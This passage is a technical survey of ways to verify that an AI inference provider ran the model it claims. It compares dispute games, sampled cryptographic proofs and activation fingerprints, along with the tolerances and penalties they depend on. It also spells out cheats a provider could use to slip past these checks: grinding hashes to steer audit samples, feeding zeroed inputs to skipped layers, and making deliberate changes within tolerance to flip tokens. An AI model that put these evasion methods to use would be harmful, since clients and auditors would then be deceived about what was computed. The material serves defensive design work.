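Recording the commitments adds 0.3% to the latency of Qwen3-8B when nobody objects. Yao and colleagues measured the cost of disputes on four models, splitting the graph in half at each round:

| Model | Rounds | Verifier's work, in forward passes | Coordinator's cost, in thousands of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 11 | 0.50–1.06 | 1,984 |
| ResNet-152 | 11 | 0.51–1.05 | 1,984 |
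| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 12 | 0.39–1.24 | 2,073 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.46–1.00 | 2,162 |

Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Posting a result that nobody disputes takes about 226,000.

The verifier reruns about half the graph in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on, or about one forward pass in total. It has already run one forward pass to find the discrepancy, so exposing a cheat probably takes between 1.4 and 2.2 passes altogether. The range is wide because some operations take far more computation than others. Splitting the graph into more slices reduces the number of rounds, which fell from about 11 to about 3 on BERT-large with 12 slices. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices.

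These figures come from FP32 runs on NVIDIA RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100 GPUs. The experiments used PyTorch's determinism settings and disabled TF32, a mode in which tensor cores round FP32 inputs to 10 fraction bits. For a provider that had to switch from BF16 to FP32, the overhead would be far more than 0.3%, because FP32 doubles the memory for weights and loses the speed of tensor cores. Keeping BF16 would require new thresholds and bounds that allow for truncation in the tensor cores.

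Yao and colleagues accept any optimization that changes only the order of rounding, such as fusing kernels or splitting sums differently. They accept quantization and approximate math functions only if the owner declares them in the commitment and calibrates thresholds for them.

### Setting the penalty

Verifiers won't rerun every request, so the penalty has to make cheating unprofitable even when most results go unchecked. Let $p$ be the chance that someone checks a given result, through either a random audit or a voluntary challenge. Let $\varepsilon_A$ be the false-acceptance rate and $\varepsilon_R$ the false-rejection rate. A cheating provider loses the penalty $S$ with probability

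$$d = p\,(1-\varepsilon_A)$$

Honest work costs the provider $C$, and running a cheaper model costs $C'$. Yao and colleagues assume that an honest provider loses $S$ with probability $\varepsilon_R$. Honesty then pays better than cheating if

$$S > \frac{C - C'}{d - \varepsilon_R}$$

Suppose an honest answer costs \$1 to compute and a cheap one \$0.20. Verifiers check 5% of results and miss one cheat in a thousand, so $d$ is 4.995%:

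| False-rejection rate | Smallest penalty that deters | Honest provider's expected loss per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$16 | \$0 |
| 1% | \$20 | \$0.20 |
| 4% | \$80 | \$3.22 |
| 5% | none | – |

At a false-rejection rate of 4%, the provider would have to charge at least \$4.22 for an answer that costs \$1. At 5%, an honest provider is punished at least as often as a dishonest one, so no penalty works.

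This is probably too pessimistic. An honest provider can be punished only when somebody checks the result, so if $\varepsilon_R$ is the error rate of a check, the chance of a wrongful penalty is $p\,\varepsilon_R$. The condition then becomes

$$S > \frac{C - C'}{p\,(1-\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_R)}$$

With a 4% error rate, the penalty needs to be only about \$17, and an honest provider loses about 3 cents per request on average. False rejections would still be unfair to the providers penalized, but they wouldn't ruin the market.

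False acceptances are harder to summarize in one number, because the provider chooses how to cheat. A tolerance might catch 99.9% of crude substitutions and miss one particular cheat every time. For that cheat, $d$ is 0, so no penalty deters it. Yao and colleagues treat this case separately and argue from their attack experiments that finding such a cheat costs more than the job pays.

Verifiers also need a reason to check. In TAO, a successful challenger receives a share of the penalty, and the published condition requires that share to cover the cost of a challenge when the provider is guilty. But a verifier has to rerun the model before knowing whether the provider is guilty. If 1% of results are fraudulent, a rerun costs \$1 and the challenger gets half the penalty, routine checking is profitable only if the penalty exceeds \$200. Volunteers can earn less as the system deters more cheating,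 so TAO also needs random audits that clients fund through fees.

The audits also have an incentive problem. Committee members earn a fee if they clear the provider and a share of the penalty if they convict. Unless the two amounts are equal, members have a financial reason to favor one verdict, which makes the assumption of an honest majority somewhat less plausible.

### Sampling operations at random

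Every verifier in TAO needs the weights, so companies that sell access to secret models can't use it unless they share the weights with a trusted auditor. Alternatively, the provider can prove cryptographically that it computed the operations correctly. Proving every operation takes an enormous amount of computation, so several systems have the provider commit to all the intermediate values and prove only a random sample of the steps between them.

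*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The provider always proves the first and last chunks, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 is wrong, a single audit finds it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%, and reaching 95% takes 160 independent audits of the same fault. The system needs no floating-point tolerance because it proves an integer version of the model. But in tests on TinyLlama, the integer version chose the same next token as the floating-point model at only about 85% of positions, so the proof doesn't certify the run that an ordinary GPU server performs.

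*TensorCommitments* (2026) audits only a sample of layers and allows a tolerance, so a provider can go undetected if its deviations are within that tolerance or in layers the audit doesn't select.

The provider must not be able to influence the sample. Many systems derive it from a hash of the commitments, which saves a round of communication. A dishonest provider can then keep making small changes to a commitment until the resulting sample avoids the bad operations. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. They therefore recommend that an outside source supply the randomness after the provider has committed.

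FlashProve-Next, Song's system for secret-weight models, can use an outside seed in this way, or it can take so many samples that retrying has almost no chance of success. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rounding contracts. The server then answers requests as usual while added code records the intermediate tensors. After each response, the provider commits to the recorded tensors, and operations are then sampled, each with probability proportional to the amount of computation it requires. The proof recomputes each sampled operation from its committed inputs and shows that the provider's output lies within the tolerance, without revealing the weights or the tensors.

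If at least half of the computing cost is bad, each sample misses the bad part with probability at most 1/2. With 105 samples and $2^{64}$ attempts, the provider's chance of success is at most

$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$$

Song takes 105 samples from each of three pools: the processing of the prompt, the computation behind the generated tokens, and the choice of those tokens. A single pool would let a provider cheat on short answers to long prompts. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, generation is only about 5% of the computation, so the provider could generate the whole answer with a model that needs less compute and stay well below the limit of one half.

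That limit is very loose. A provider that cheats on 10% of the computation would pass a single sample of 105 with probability $0.9^{105}$, or about 1 in 64,000. If a hash determines the sample, the provider can expect to succeed after about 64,000 attempts, each of which may need only a new random salt and another hash. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples, and proofs would need 6.6 times the resources.

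### Contracts and kernels

The rounding contract that the provider committed to sets the tolerance for each sampled operation. Song provides templates for storing a number in a given format, dot products, split sums, elementwise functions, attention, and sums across several GPUs. The chunked linear attention in models such as Mamba-2 has no proven template yet, so the guarantee that an honest provider can always pass does not cover those models.

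Because tolerances became useless after two matrix products in a row, the provider must record the input of every matrix product and every attention operation, after any quantization. The proof treats steps that need less compute, such as normalization, as the end of the preceding operation, so no error bound passes through a second matrix product. For typical dense models, this requires recording about seven times as many values as recording only at layer boundaries. The first version of the recording code reduced throughput on Qwen3-0.6B by 53 to 85%. A later version, which copies data without stopping the GPU, reduced throughput on Qwen3-4B by 1 to 13%.

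Honest kernels don't always meet their contracts. By default, PyTorch lets NVIDIA's matrix library store some partial sums in BF16. When Song tested this setting on Qwen3-0.6B, errors in 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two kinds of matrix product exceeded the tolerance during prompt processing, by a factor of up to 31. Keeping the partial sums and the final logits in FP32 fixed this and reduced throughput by 1 to 3%. In another case, the activation function SiLU returned exactly 0 for an input below −88.7 because an exponential overflowed. The error was five times the absolute allowance, which Song then raised from $2^{-126}$ to $2^{-120}$.

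With these corrections, Song found no false rejections in 392,928 blocks from two small models on an Ada GPU. The Blackwell test also had none in its 1.85 million blocks, of which 863,232 came from matrix products and 983,040 from expert layers. The five models ranged from 0.8 to 30 billion parameters and included FP8 and 4-bit versions.

In the first of these tests, the largest honest error was 99.4% of the tolerance. Rounding a result to BF16 can use up the whole allowance for that step but can't exceed it, so an error this close to the limit is less worrying than it looks. For attention and the other operations whose limits depend on assumptions about the kernel, the largest errors were 69 to 83% of the tolerance.

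The system needs a very low rate of false rejections because the model is secret. Whether an honest response passes depends on hidden activations, so the client learns something about them from each failure. At a failure rate of one in a million, a client who sent about a million carefully chosen requests could learn something the proof was supposed to hide. This favors proven bounds over measured thresholds, which always leave some chance of rejecting an honest response.

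The calibration can't establish such a low rate. Even if the 1.85 million blocks were independent, zero failures would only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1.6 per million. A proof samples 210 pieces of computation, so at that rate about one honest response in 3,000 would fail. Song's guarantee therefore depends on the kernels meeting their contracts, which the tests support but don't prove.

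Checks on the router, which sends each token to a few expert subnetworks, are much weaker than those on matrix products. The system accepted all 73,728 honest routing decisions. But when Song swapped one expert for another, it detected only 11.5% of the swaps on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 38% on gpt-oss-20b. Song attributes the missed swaps to exact ties between experts, where either choice is legitimate.

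### The loophole of all-zero inputs

A dishonest provider can pass a local check by choosing an input that makes the operation trivial. Any matrix times a vector of zeros is zero, and so is attention over value vectors that are all zero. If the provider skips a layer and records zeros as the inputs and outputs of the layer's matrix products, each product is exactly correct.

Song tried this on Qwen3-0.6B by skipping every second layer, which saved 38% of the computation. The only operations that failed their checks were the normalizations that should have produced nonzero inputs for the skipped layers. Counted separately, these normalizations make up 0.011% of the computation, so a sample of 105 operations would include one of them about 1% of the time.

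Treating each normalization as the tail of the preceding operation raised the share that counted as bad to 11.3%, still far below the real saving. Song therefore changed how the system attributes compute to failures, so that a provider can't skip a compute-heavy matrix product and have only a small faulty normalization count as bad. The system still checks every matrix product separately, but it groups operations into larger units, such as the attention half or the feed-forward half of a layer, and counts a whole unit as bad if any operation in it fails. A unit also counts as bad if there is a failure in any of the earlier units that feed into it, up to three levels back.

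For the skipped layers, Song reports a bad share of 38% in one place and 98.7% in another. The higher figure presumably includes layers that were computed but took their inputs from skipped ones. A share of 38% would be below the default limit of one half, so the formal guarantee would not cover it. Even at 38%, a provider who tried $2^{64}$ samples would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding one that missed all the bad units.

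Following inputs back three levels makes proofs take roughly ten times as much compute. Song's complete 315-sample proof for Qwen3-0.6B went back only one level.

A provider can still exploit the limit of three. In an 80-layer model, it could compute the first six layers of the prompt properly and then replace the hidden states with zeros. This would save 92% of the prompt's computation, but only units close to the replacement would count as bad. Song estimates that these units make up about 4% of the computation. Tracing every input back to the start would close this gap, but the work required would grow with the number of layers. Song instead declares this cheat out of scope, on the grounds that nobody would use it except to fool the proof system. The cheat's effect on the quality of the answers is unknown.

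TAO doesn't have this loophole. A verifier who reruns the whole model will notice that the first zeroed tensor should not be zero, and the dispute will lead to the operation that produced it, however little compute that operation takes.

### What each system takes on trust

The two systems place their trust in different people and components:

| | TAO | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the weights | Anyone who challenges a result, and the committee for the disputed operation | Only the provider |
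| Who must be honest | Someone who checks, and most of the committee when the bound doesn't settle the dispute | Nobody, if the sample comes from a hash; otherwise whoever supplies the seed |
| What honest hardware must do | Follow IEEE rounding and stay within thresholds measured on known devices | Meet the error limits in the contract |
| What happens if it doesn't | An honest provider may lose a deposit | An honest provider can't produce a proof |
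| Cost of checking one response | About one forward pass, plus a dispute if needed | About 100 times the original inference, paid by the provider |

The last figure comes from Qwen3-0.6B, where Song needed 570 seconds to prove a response that had taken 5.5 seconds to generate, using the version with an outside seed and 153 samples. An ordinary processor verified the proof in 11 seconds. Song suggests proving about 1% of responses, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them. This would still use about as much computing power as serving the model, and proving only a sample would bring back the need for penalties. In the earlier example, with no false rejections and a 1% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed \$80.

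FlashProve-Next also relies on cryptographic assumptions, such as treating its hash functions as ideal random functions. Song checked much of the security argument, including the sample counts, in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The Lean proofs don't cover the rules for how rounding errors pass through an operation. Song proved those rules by hand and tested them on real models.

In both systems, someone still has to confirm that the committed weights are the ones the client is paying for. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment identifies a set of weights, not the name they are sold under. A provider who commits to a quantized model and runs it faithfully will pass every check.

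## Tolerances measured on real hardware

A proved bound must cover every pattern of rounding errors that its assumptions allow, even those that almost never occur. A verifier who will accept weaker evidence can run the model honestly on several GPUs, measure how far the results differ, and set the tolerance somewhat above the largest difference. The committee in TAO uses such thresholds when it votes. Other systems use measured thresholds to check the output of a whole network, where proved bounds are useless.

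### Setting a threshold from honest runs

Yao and colleagues calibrate each model as follows:

1. They run it in FP32 on 50 sample inputs on each of their four NVIDIA GPUs.
2. For every operation, input and pair of GPUs, they compute the absolute and relative difference between the two outputs at each element.
3. They summarize each set of differences by 23 percentiles, from the smallest difference to the largest.
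4. At each percentile, they keep the largest value that any input and any pair of GPUs produced.
5. They multiply that value by three.

They use percentiles because a tensor's size depends on the length of the input, so they can't fix a separate limit for each element in advance. To check a result, the verifier computes the same percentiles $q(p)$ of its own differences from the provider and compares them with the thresholds $\tau(p)$. The result passes if

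$$\max_{p}\left\{\frac{q_{\mathrm{abs}}(p)}{\tau_{\mathrm{abs}}(p)},\ \frac{q_{\mathrm{rel}}(p)}{\tau_{\mathrm{rel}}(p)}\right\} \le 1$$

This is stricter than a limit on the largest difference alone. If the thresholds are $10^{-4}$ for the largest difference and $10^{-6}$ for the median, a provider could change a few elements by up to $10^{-4}$, but at least half of all elements would have to stay within $10^{-6}$.

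Yao and colleagues also tested whether 50 inputs are enough. They tracked the median difference as they added inputs, and for 90% of operations it changed by at most 5% over the last ten inputs. But the thresholds come from the maximum over inputs, and a stable median is weak evidence that the maximum has stabilized.

The method would need changes for BF16, where two honest tensors computed from the same inputs often match in more than 99% of elements and differ by a full step in the rest. Every error percentile up to the 99th is then zero, and multiplying by three, or any other safety factor, leaves those tolerances at zero. An honest run in which slightly more than 1% of elements differed would therefore fail.

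### How much tighter the measured thresholds are

The measured differences for transformers are far below the theoretical bounds:

| Model | Measured difference between GPUs | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | at most $10^{-6}$ for 80% of operations | around $10^{-3}$ for 69% of operations |
| Qwen3-8B | mostly $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | mostly $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| ResNet-152 | around $10^{-5}$ | around $10^{-5}$, with some much larger |

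Yao and colleagues explain the gap by the mixed signs in real data, which make rounding errors cancel. For most operations in the image classifier ResNet-152, however, the measured tolerances are only slightly tighter than the theoretical bounds.

The table probably overstates the practical advantage for transformers. The measured figures are averages, at least for BERT-large, while the threshold is three times the largest value at each percentile, so the threshold must be closer to the bound than the averages are. The two columns also aren't directly comparable, because the bound limits the distance from the exact answer, while the measurements are distances between the outputs of two NVIDIA GPUs. If both GPUs approximate an exponential the same way, the approximation error doesn't show up in the difference between their outputs, but a GPU from another manufacturer could reveal it.

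### Errors inherited from earlier operations

Yao and colleagues appear to calibrate their thresholds by running the whole model on each GPU, without giving each operation the same inputs on every GPU. The thresholds therefore probably include errors carried over from earlier operations.

Such thresholds are right for the start of a dispute, when the verifier has rerun the whole model and its values have drifted from the provider's as they did in the calibration runs. They are too loose for the final check, where both sides start from agreed inputs and only the operation's own rounding can differ. For example, a ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, so two honest GPUs with identical inputs must return identical outputs. A threshold calibrated on whole runs would still allow three times the difference that the ReLU inherited from earlier operations in those runs.

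This error doesn't make honest providers more likely to fail, but it lets dishonest ones deviate further than any honest GPU would. The extra margin may be small in FP32, where the measured differences didn't grow with depth. It could be much larger in BF16, where hidden states in Cankaya's measurements differed by up to 5% after 28 layers, whereas rounding a single result to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%.

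If the calibration did use identical inputs, the thresholds would suit the final check but might be too tight for comparing whole runs, so an honest provider could face a dispute. Calibrating separately for each comparison would solve the problem in either case. A verifier could save the inputs of every operation from one GPU, feed them to all the others, and use the resulting thresholds only for the final check.

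### Comparing the largest activations

Measured thresholds also let the verifier use a much simpler check, which compares only the last hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its logits. The tolerance then covers the error accumulated across the entire network.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), from Prime Intellect, does this with 258 bytes for every 32 generated tokens. Storing the hidden states would take about 262,000 bytes for Llama-3.1-8B. The method keeps only the 128 largest activations, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. When a layer adds its result to the hidden state, two numbers may cancel to exactly zero on one GPU and leave a small remainder on another. In 2,000 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the exponents of two honest runs differed for 8.5% of all activations at token 2,048, but for only 0.5% of the 128 largest.

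The provider has to record both the positions and the values of these activations. Ong and colleagues encode both in a polynomial, so the positions don't need to be stored separately. They treat each position as an $x$ coordinate and the bits of the activation as a whole number $y$. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through the resulting 128 points, so its coefficients are enough to represent them. The arithmetic is modular and uses integers, so the encoding adds no rounding errors. The 128 coefficients take 2 bytes each, and the modulus that keeps the positions distinct takes 2 more, for a total of 258 bytes.

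To check the record, the verifier runs the prompt and the response through the model in a single pass and finds its own 128 largest activations. It then evaluates the provider's polynomial at the positions of those activations. Where both sides kept the same position, the polynomial returns the provider's value. Elsewhere it returns an essentially arbitrary number, whose exponent will rarely match the verifier's. When the exponents match, the verifier compares the 7 fraction bits as whole numbers.

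These are the limits for BF16, with the worst results that Ong and colleagues found in honest runs across GPUs and attention kernels:

| Comparison over 128 activations | Worst honest result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents that don't match | 28 | 90 |
| Mean difference in fraction bits | 6.3 | 10 |
| Median difference in fraction bits | 4 | 8 |

The GPU tests used one A100, one RTX 4090 and a pair of RTX 4090s, in all nine combinations of provider and verifier. They covered three models and 400 prompts, with 512 new tokens per prompt. Every honest result passed. In other tests the method rejected every response from a different model, every response to an altered system prompt, and every BF16 run presented as FP32.

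These results are less conclusive than they look because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after examining error statistics from some of the same tests. The limits are also loose. A provider can pass with only 38 of 128 exponents correct, and a difference of 10 in the fraction bits is 4 to 8% of the value. Rounding a weight to FP8 changes it by at most about 6%, so the small margin they found between FP8 and BF16 is unsurprising. They suggest that the method might separate the two reliably only when provider and verifier use the same device set-up and attention kernel.

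### Comparing random projections

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compress the whole hidden state instead of selecting its largest elements. In their method, Activation-DiFR, both sides use a shared random seed to generate a matrix $P$ with $k$ rows, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The provider sends $f = Pa$ for its hidden state $a$, and the verifier computes $\hat f = P\hat a$ from its own. The score is the distance

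$$d = \lVert f - \hat f\rVert_2 = \lVert P(a-\hat a)\rVert_2$$

Projection multiplies the squared distance by $k/D$ on average, where $D$ is the number of elements in the hidden state. For $k = 8$ and $D = 4096$, the projected distance is typically about 4% of the original. A single projection may give a distance well above or below this average, but averaging over several tokens reduces the noise. Honest and dishonest differences shrink by the same factor on average.

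The method needed as few as two tokens to separate 4-bit weights from honest BF16 runs with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds that reject at most 1% of honest batches. The method needed about four tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest runs vary more. Detecting an 8-bit key-value cache, a subtler change, took up to 16 to 20 tokens on this model.

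The amount of data needed depends heavily on whether the two sides use the same hardware. These are the bytes per token needed to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of at least 0.999, with the verifier on an H200:

| Model and provider's GPU | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100 | 7.25 | 32 |

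When the provider's GPU is an A100 instead of an H200, Activation-DiFR needs 26 times as much data to detect the same cheat. TOPLOC's standard record is 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, which would fall well short of the amount needed with the A100.

Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single set of limits fails to detect small changes such as quantization. But when they used TOPLOC's data to train a separate threshold for each comparison, TOPLOC also detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens. The weakness is therefore more in the limits than in the recorded activations.

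Their results may be somewhat optimistic. They trained each threshold on half of the tokens and tested it on the other half, so tokens from the same response could be in both halves. They also trained a separate threshold for each cheat, whereas a real verifier has to choose one threshold without knowing which cheat to expect. A 1% false-rejection rate would be acceptable for a warning system but high for one that confiscates deposits.

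Both methods check that the activations fit the text, but not how the provider chose the text. A companion method, Token-DiFR, checks that choice by comparing the tokens themselves.

### The cost of rerunning the model

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also compares hidden states, for a network in which independent GPU owners serve a model together. The nodes commit to their hidden states, a public random process selects some entries, and a smart contract compares the provider's entries with the verifiers'. The thresholds are statistical and come from tests on real hardware.

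Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% of the resources needed for inference, and Ong and colleagues say it can be up to 100 times faster than inference. Karvonen and colleagues cite only three to five times the throughput in practice. The verifier performs roughly the same arithmetic as the provider, but it saves time because it already has the full response and can process all the tokens at once, which uses the GPU better than generating them one by one. The saving should be smaller if the provider already batches many requests.

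The 1% figure is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues calculate it as the prompt's share of all tokens, but the verifier also has to process the response.

### What clean test runs can establish

Yao and colleagues ran 1,000 honest computations through their system, and none led to a dispute. If the true false-rejection rate is $r$ and the runs are independent, the chance of no disputes is $(1-r)^{1000}$. This is about 5% when $r$ is 0.3%, so the test can't rule out rates up to about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a marketplace that checked 50,000 honest results a day would wrongly reject about 150 of them. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a dispute.

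The test may also have used only a few of the thresholds. A dispute starts when the final output differs too much, so a run can pass without anyone comparing the results of the thousands of operations inside the model.

Without the safety factor of three, almost every honest run would probably exceed a threshold somewhere. If the 50 calibration inputs and one new input come from the same source, each of the 51 is equally likely to produce the largest difference, so the new one exceeds the previous maximum with probability 1/51, or about 2%. That probability applies to each of 46 percentile thresholds for each of 1,000 to 5,000 operations.

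The benefit of the factor of three depends on how quickly large differences become rare. If the differences follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding three times the previous maximum is far below one in 100,000. If doubling the size of a difference makes it only four times as rare, the chance is about $2\% / 9 \approx 0.2\%$ per threshold. Fifty inputs are too few to distinguish these cases, because they are unlikely to produce the large differences needed to do so.

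Testing more inputs would make a tolerance more reliable only for similar data. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR both used prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, with responses of at most 2,048 and 512 tokens respectively. These tests don't cover a 20,000-token answer, and TOPLOC found that differences in the fraction bits grew moderately with a token's position in the response. The tests also leave out the very repetitive prompts that can make rounding errors accumulate in one direction.

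### New devices and software

A change of hardware or software can make calibration data obsolete, even if the sample was large. PyTorch, for example, allows partial sums in BF16 by default. On Llama-3.2-1B, Song found that this setting pushed all 1,728 tested rows of one kind of matrix product beyond a tolerance that assumed FP32 sums. Across the affected products, the largest error was 39 times the tolerance, so a safety factor of three would not have covered it. The problem occurred only while the model processed prompts, so a calibration based on generated tokens alone would have missed it.

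Yao and colleagues acknowledge that new devices, kernels and libraries may cause disputes between honest parties. They propose a list of permitted configurations, each calibrated in advance. If an unlisted configuration causes a harmless difference, the parties would settle the dispute and then update the thresholds. But the committee would need to determine that the difference was harmless, probably by rerunning the operation on the same hardware and software that the provider used.

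Calibration takes little compute. Four GPUs with three software versions each make 12 configurations and 66 pairs, but 50 inputs require only 600 runs, because each run is used in many pairs. It's harder to find and get access to every configuration that honest providers use.

The thresholds come from the largest difference between any pair of hardware configurations, so adding a configuration can raise them but never lower them. One unusually noisy configuration therefore lets every provider deviate further without failing the check. Separate thresholds for each pair would avoid this, but a dishonest provider could then claim to use the noisiest hardware on the list.

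Setting a tolerance also requires deciding which configurations count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, at the same nominal precision. The largest differences in token scores were about as large as those caused by an 8-bit cache in vLLM. They left these runs out of their main calibration because including them would have made the 8-bit cache look acceptable. With the runs excluded, an ordinary provider using Hugging Face's software would risk rejection.

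For practical use, they suggest choosing the tolerance directly. The verifier introduces a known change, such as an 8-bit cache, into one reference set-up and accepts differences up to the size that change produces. The verifier then does not need to test every honest configuration. The threshold becomes a decision about how much degradation the client will accept, rather than an estimate of hardware noise, and a provider may degrade its output up to that limit.

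### Whether a fixed tolerance can suit every input

Song argues that for matrix products with inputs rounded to BF16, no tolerance fixed in advance can work for all inputs, however many runs the verifier measures. Suppose one output is 100.24 − 100.26. BF16 numbers of this size are 0.5 apart, so the inputs are rounded to 100 and 100.5. An honest GPU then returns −0.5, although the exact answer is −0.02.

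A relative tolerance would have to allow an error of 2,400%. An absolute tolerance of 0.5 would be enough here, but if both inputs are 1,024 times as large, the error grows to about 492. A tolerance of 500 would accept almost any result when the inputs are small. Scaling the tolerance to the norm of the whole output vector doesn't solve the problem, because an input can make all the elements cancel at once. A bound computed from the inputs avoids this problem.

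Song accepts that a fixed tolerance can still work on natural activations, and the tests by Yao and colleagues and by Ong and colleagues support this. Models rarely produce arbitrary combinations of inputs, and normalization keeps most values at similar scales. The disagreement is about who chooses the input. In an inference service, the client chooses it and may want the provider to fail.

Ong and colleagues also warn that a client could search for prompts that cause a lot of cancellation early in the network, so that honest runs diverge over a long response. In TAO, a client who found such a prompt could send it, challenge the honest answer and collect part of the provider's deposit. The theoretical bound wouldn't protect the provider, because the committee would still apply the measured thresholds. Yao and colleagues tested only attacks by dishonest providers, and Ong and colleagues left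 the question to future work, so nobody knows how hard these prompts are to find.

For a dot product, a verifier could reduce the risk by dividing each honest difference by $\sum |x_i y_i|$, taking the largest ratio and multiplying it by three. The tolerance for a new input would be that number times the new $\sum |x_i y_i|$, so it would grow when large terms cancel. If the largest measured ratio for FP32 products of length 4,096 were $10^{-6}$, the tolerance would be $3 \times 10^{-6} \sum |x_i y_i|$, about a fifth of the probabilistic bound with $\lambda = 4$. A client could still make honest results exceed the tolerance by supplying data that makes rounding errors accumulate in one direction, because the ratio would then be larger than in any calibration run.

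## What a dishonest provider can change within the tolerance

A tolerance wide enough to accept every honest result also accepts some dishonest ones. How much this matters depends on what the provider wants. To save money, a provider has to run a cheaper computation on many requests, which usually changes the numbers a lot. But a provider who wants to give one client a particular wrong answer can run the right model and make small, deliberate changes to its intermediate results.

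### Cheating to save money

Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090 and found only small differences between the hidden states. They then replaced the model on the RTX 5090 with a copy quantized by AWQ, a method that usually stores weights in 4 bits. The differences became much larger, and simple statistical tests could tell the two cases apart.

This kind of cheating also leaves a lot of evidence. A cheaper model saves money only if it serves many requests, so a verifier can average scores over many tokens. If the scores are independent, the noise in the average over $n$ tokens shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A shift of one tenth of a single score's standard deviation equals three standard errors after 900 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues needed only about 300 tokens of generated text to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, without seeing any activations.

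Less aggressive cost-cutting is harder to detect, as Song's layer check showed with weights rounded to FP8. A large deviation doesn't prove bad intent. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the model from generating its most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

### The smallest harmful change

A deliberate change may affect only one answer, so the verifier can't average over many tokens to find it. The check has to catch it directly. Let $H$ be the largest difference an honest provider can produce and $M$ the smallest change that does harm. The tolerance $\tau$ protects both sides only if

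$$H \le \tau < M$$

A correct error bound guarantees that an honest provider's rounding error falls within the tolerance, but a dishonest provider may still be able to change the model's answer without exceeding it. The verifier calculates the bound from the number format, the number of terms and the size of the inputs, none of which determines how far a result has to move before the answer changes.

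That distance depends on the model and the input. Suppose the top answer's score leads another's by $m$, and this lead can change by at most $K$ per unit of change in a hidden state. Then no change shorter than $m/K$ can reverse their order. If $K = 10$, a lead of 2 rules out a reversal for changes shorter than 0.2, but a lead of 0.001 does so only for changes shorter than 0.0001. Language models often give two possible next tokens nearly equal scores, so no fixed tolerance above zero can rule out every change of token.

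Many of these changes are harmless, and honest GPUs also disagree about near-ties. But the two leading tokens could be "approve" and "reject", and the provider's choice between them would matter a great deal to the client. Unverified variation could also carry hidden information, and Karvonen and colleagues mention parallel work on detecting this in language models.

Deliberate changes can also accumulate in one direction, which honest errors rarely do. Suppose 1,000 operations affect a score equally, each with a tolerance of $\tau$. If honest errors are typically $\tau/100$ and have random signs, they move the score by about $0.3\tau$ in total. A provider who uses the full tolerance every time, always in the same direction, moves it by $1{,}000\tau$, about 3,000 times as far.

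Engineers who look for hardware faults have a similar problem with loose thresholds. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) study checks that detect when a chip has silently computed a matrix product wrongly, and report that an earlier probabilistic method set its thresholds 160 to 4,200 times higher than the actual rounding errors. Many of a faulty chip's errors will probably still be large enough to notice, because they occur by accident, but a dishonest provider can deliberately keep every error just below the threshold.

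### Tests of deliberate changes in TAO

Yao and colleagues tested whether such changes could alter answers under their protocol, TAO. They assumed the provider knows the model, the input and all the tolerances. The provider can change intermediate results but not the weights or the graph of operations, because the commitments fix both. They searched automatically for changes that would make the model choose a specified wrong answer while staying within the tolerance at each operation.

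The tests used BERT-large to classify texts, ResNet-152 to label photographs and Qwen3-8B to predict the next token. For each input, Yao and colleagues ranked the wrong answers by how far they scored below the top one, divided the ranking into fifths, and picked one answer at random from each fifth as a target. They tested the calculated bounds on 500 inputs (2,500 targets) and the measured thresholds on 250 inputs (1,250 targets).

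The table shows how often the search succeeded, as a range over the five groups of targets:

| Tolerance for each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound ($\lambda = 4$) | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Half the probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | below 1% |
| Measured thresholds, including three times the measured differences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

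The worst-case bound gives honest providers the firmest guarantee because it leaves room for even unlikely rounding errors. A dishonest provider can use all of that room, so this bound gave the weakest protection against dishonest providers. Over all five groups, the search changed BERT-large's answer in about 31% of attempts and Qwen3-8B's in about 9%.

The figure for Qwen3-8B is probably too low. Under the worst-case bound, the failed attempts closed an average of 89 to 98% of the gap between the original answer and the target, and a somewhat better search might have closed the rest. The zeros may also be too low, because a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful change exists.

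The failed attempts also show how much influence each tolerance leaves. These are the average changes in the score gap for failed attempts on the nearest fifth of targets, with the share of the gap closed:

| Tolerance for each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 8.3 (94%) | 2.7 (34%) | 18.9 (98%) |
| Probabilistic bound | 0.71 (8.9%) | 0.50 (6.7%) | 7.3 (40%) |
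| Three times the measured differences | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.94 (12%) | 2.1 (11%) |

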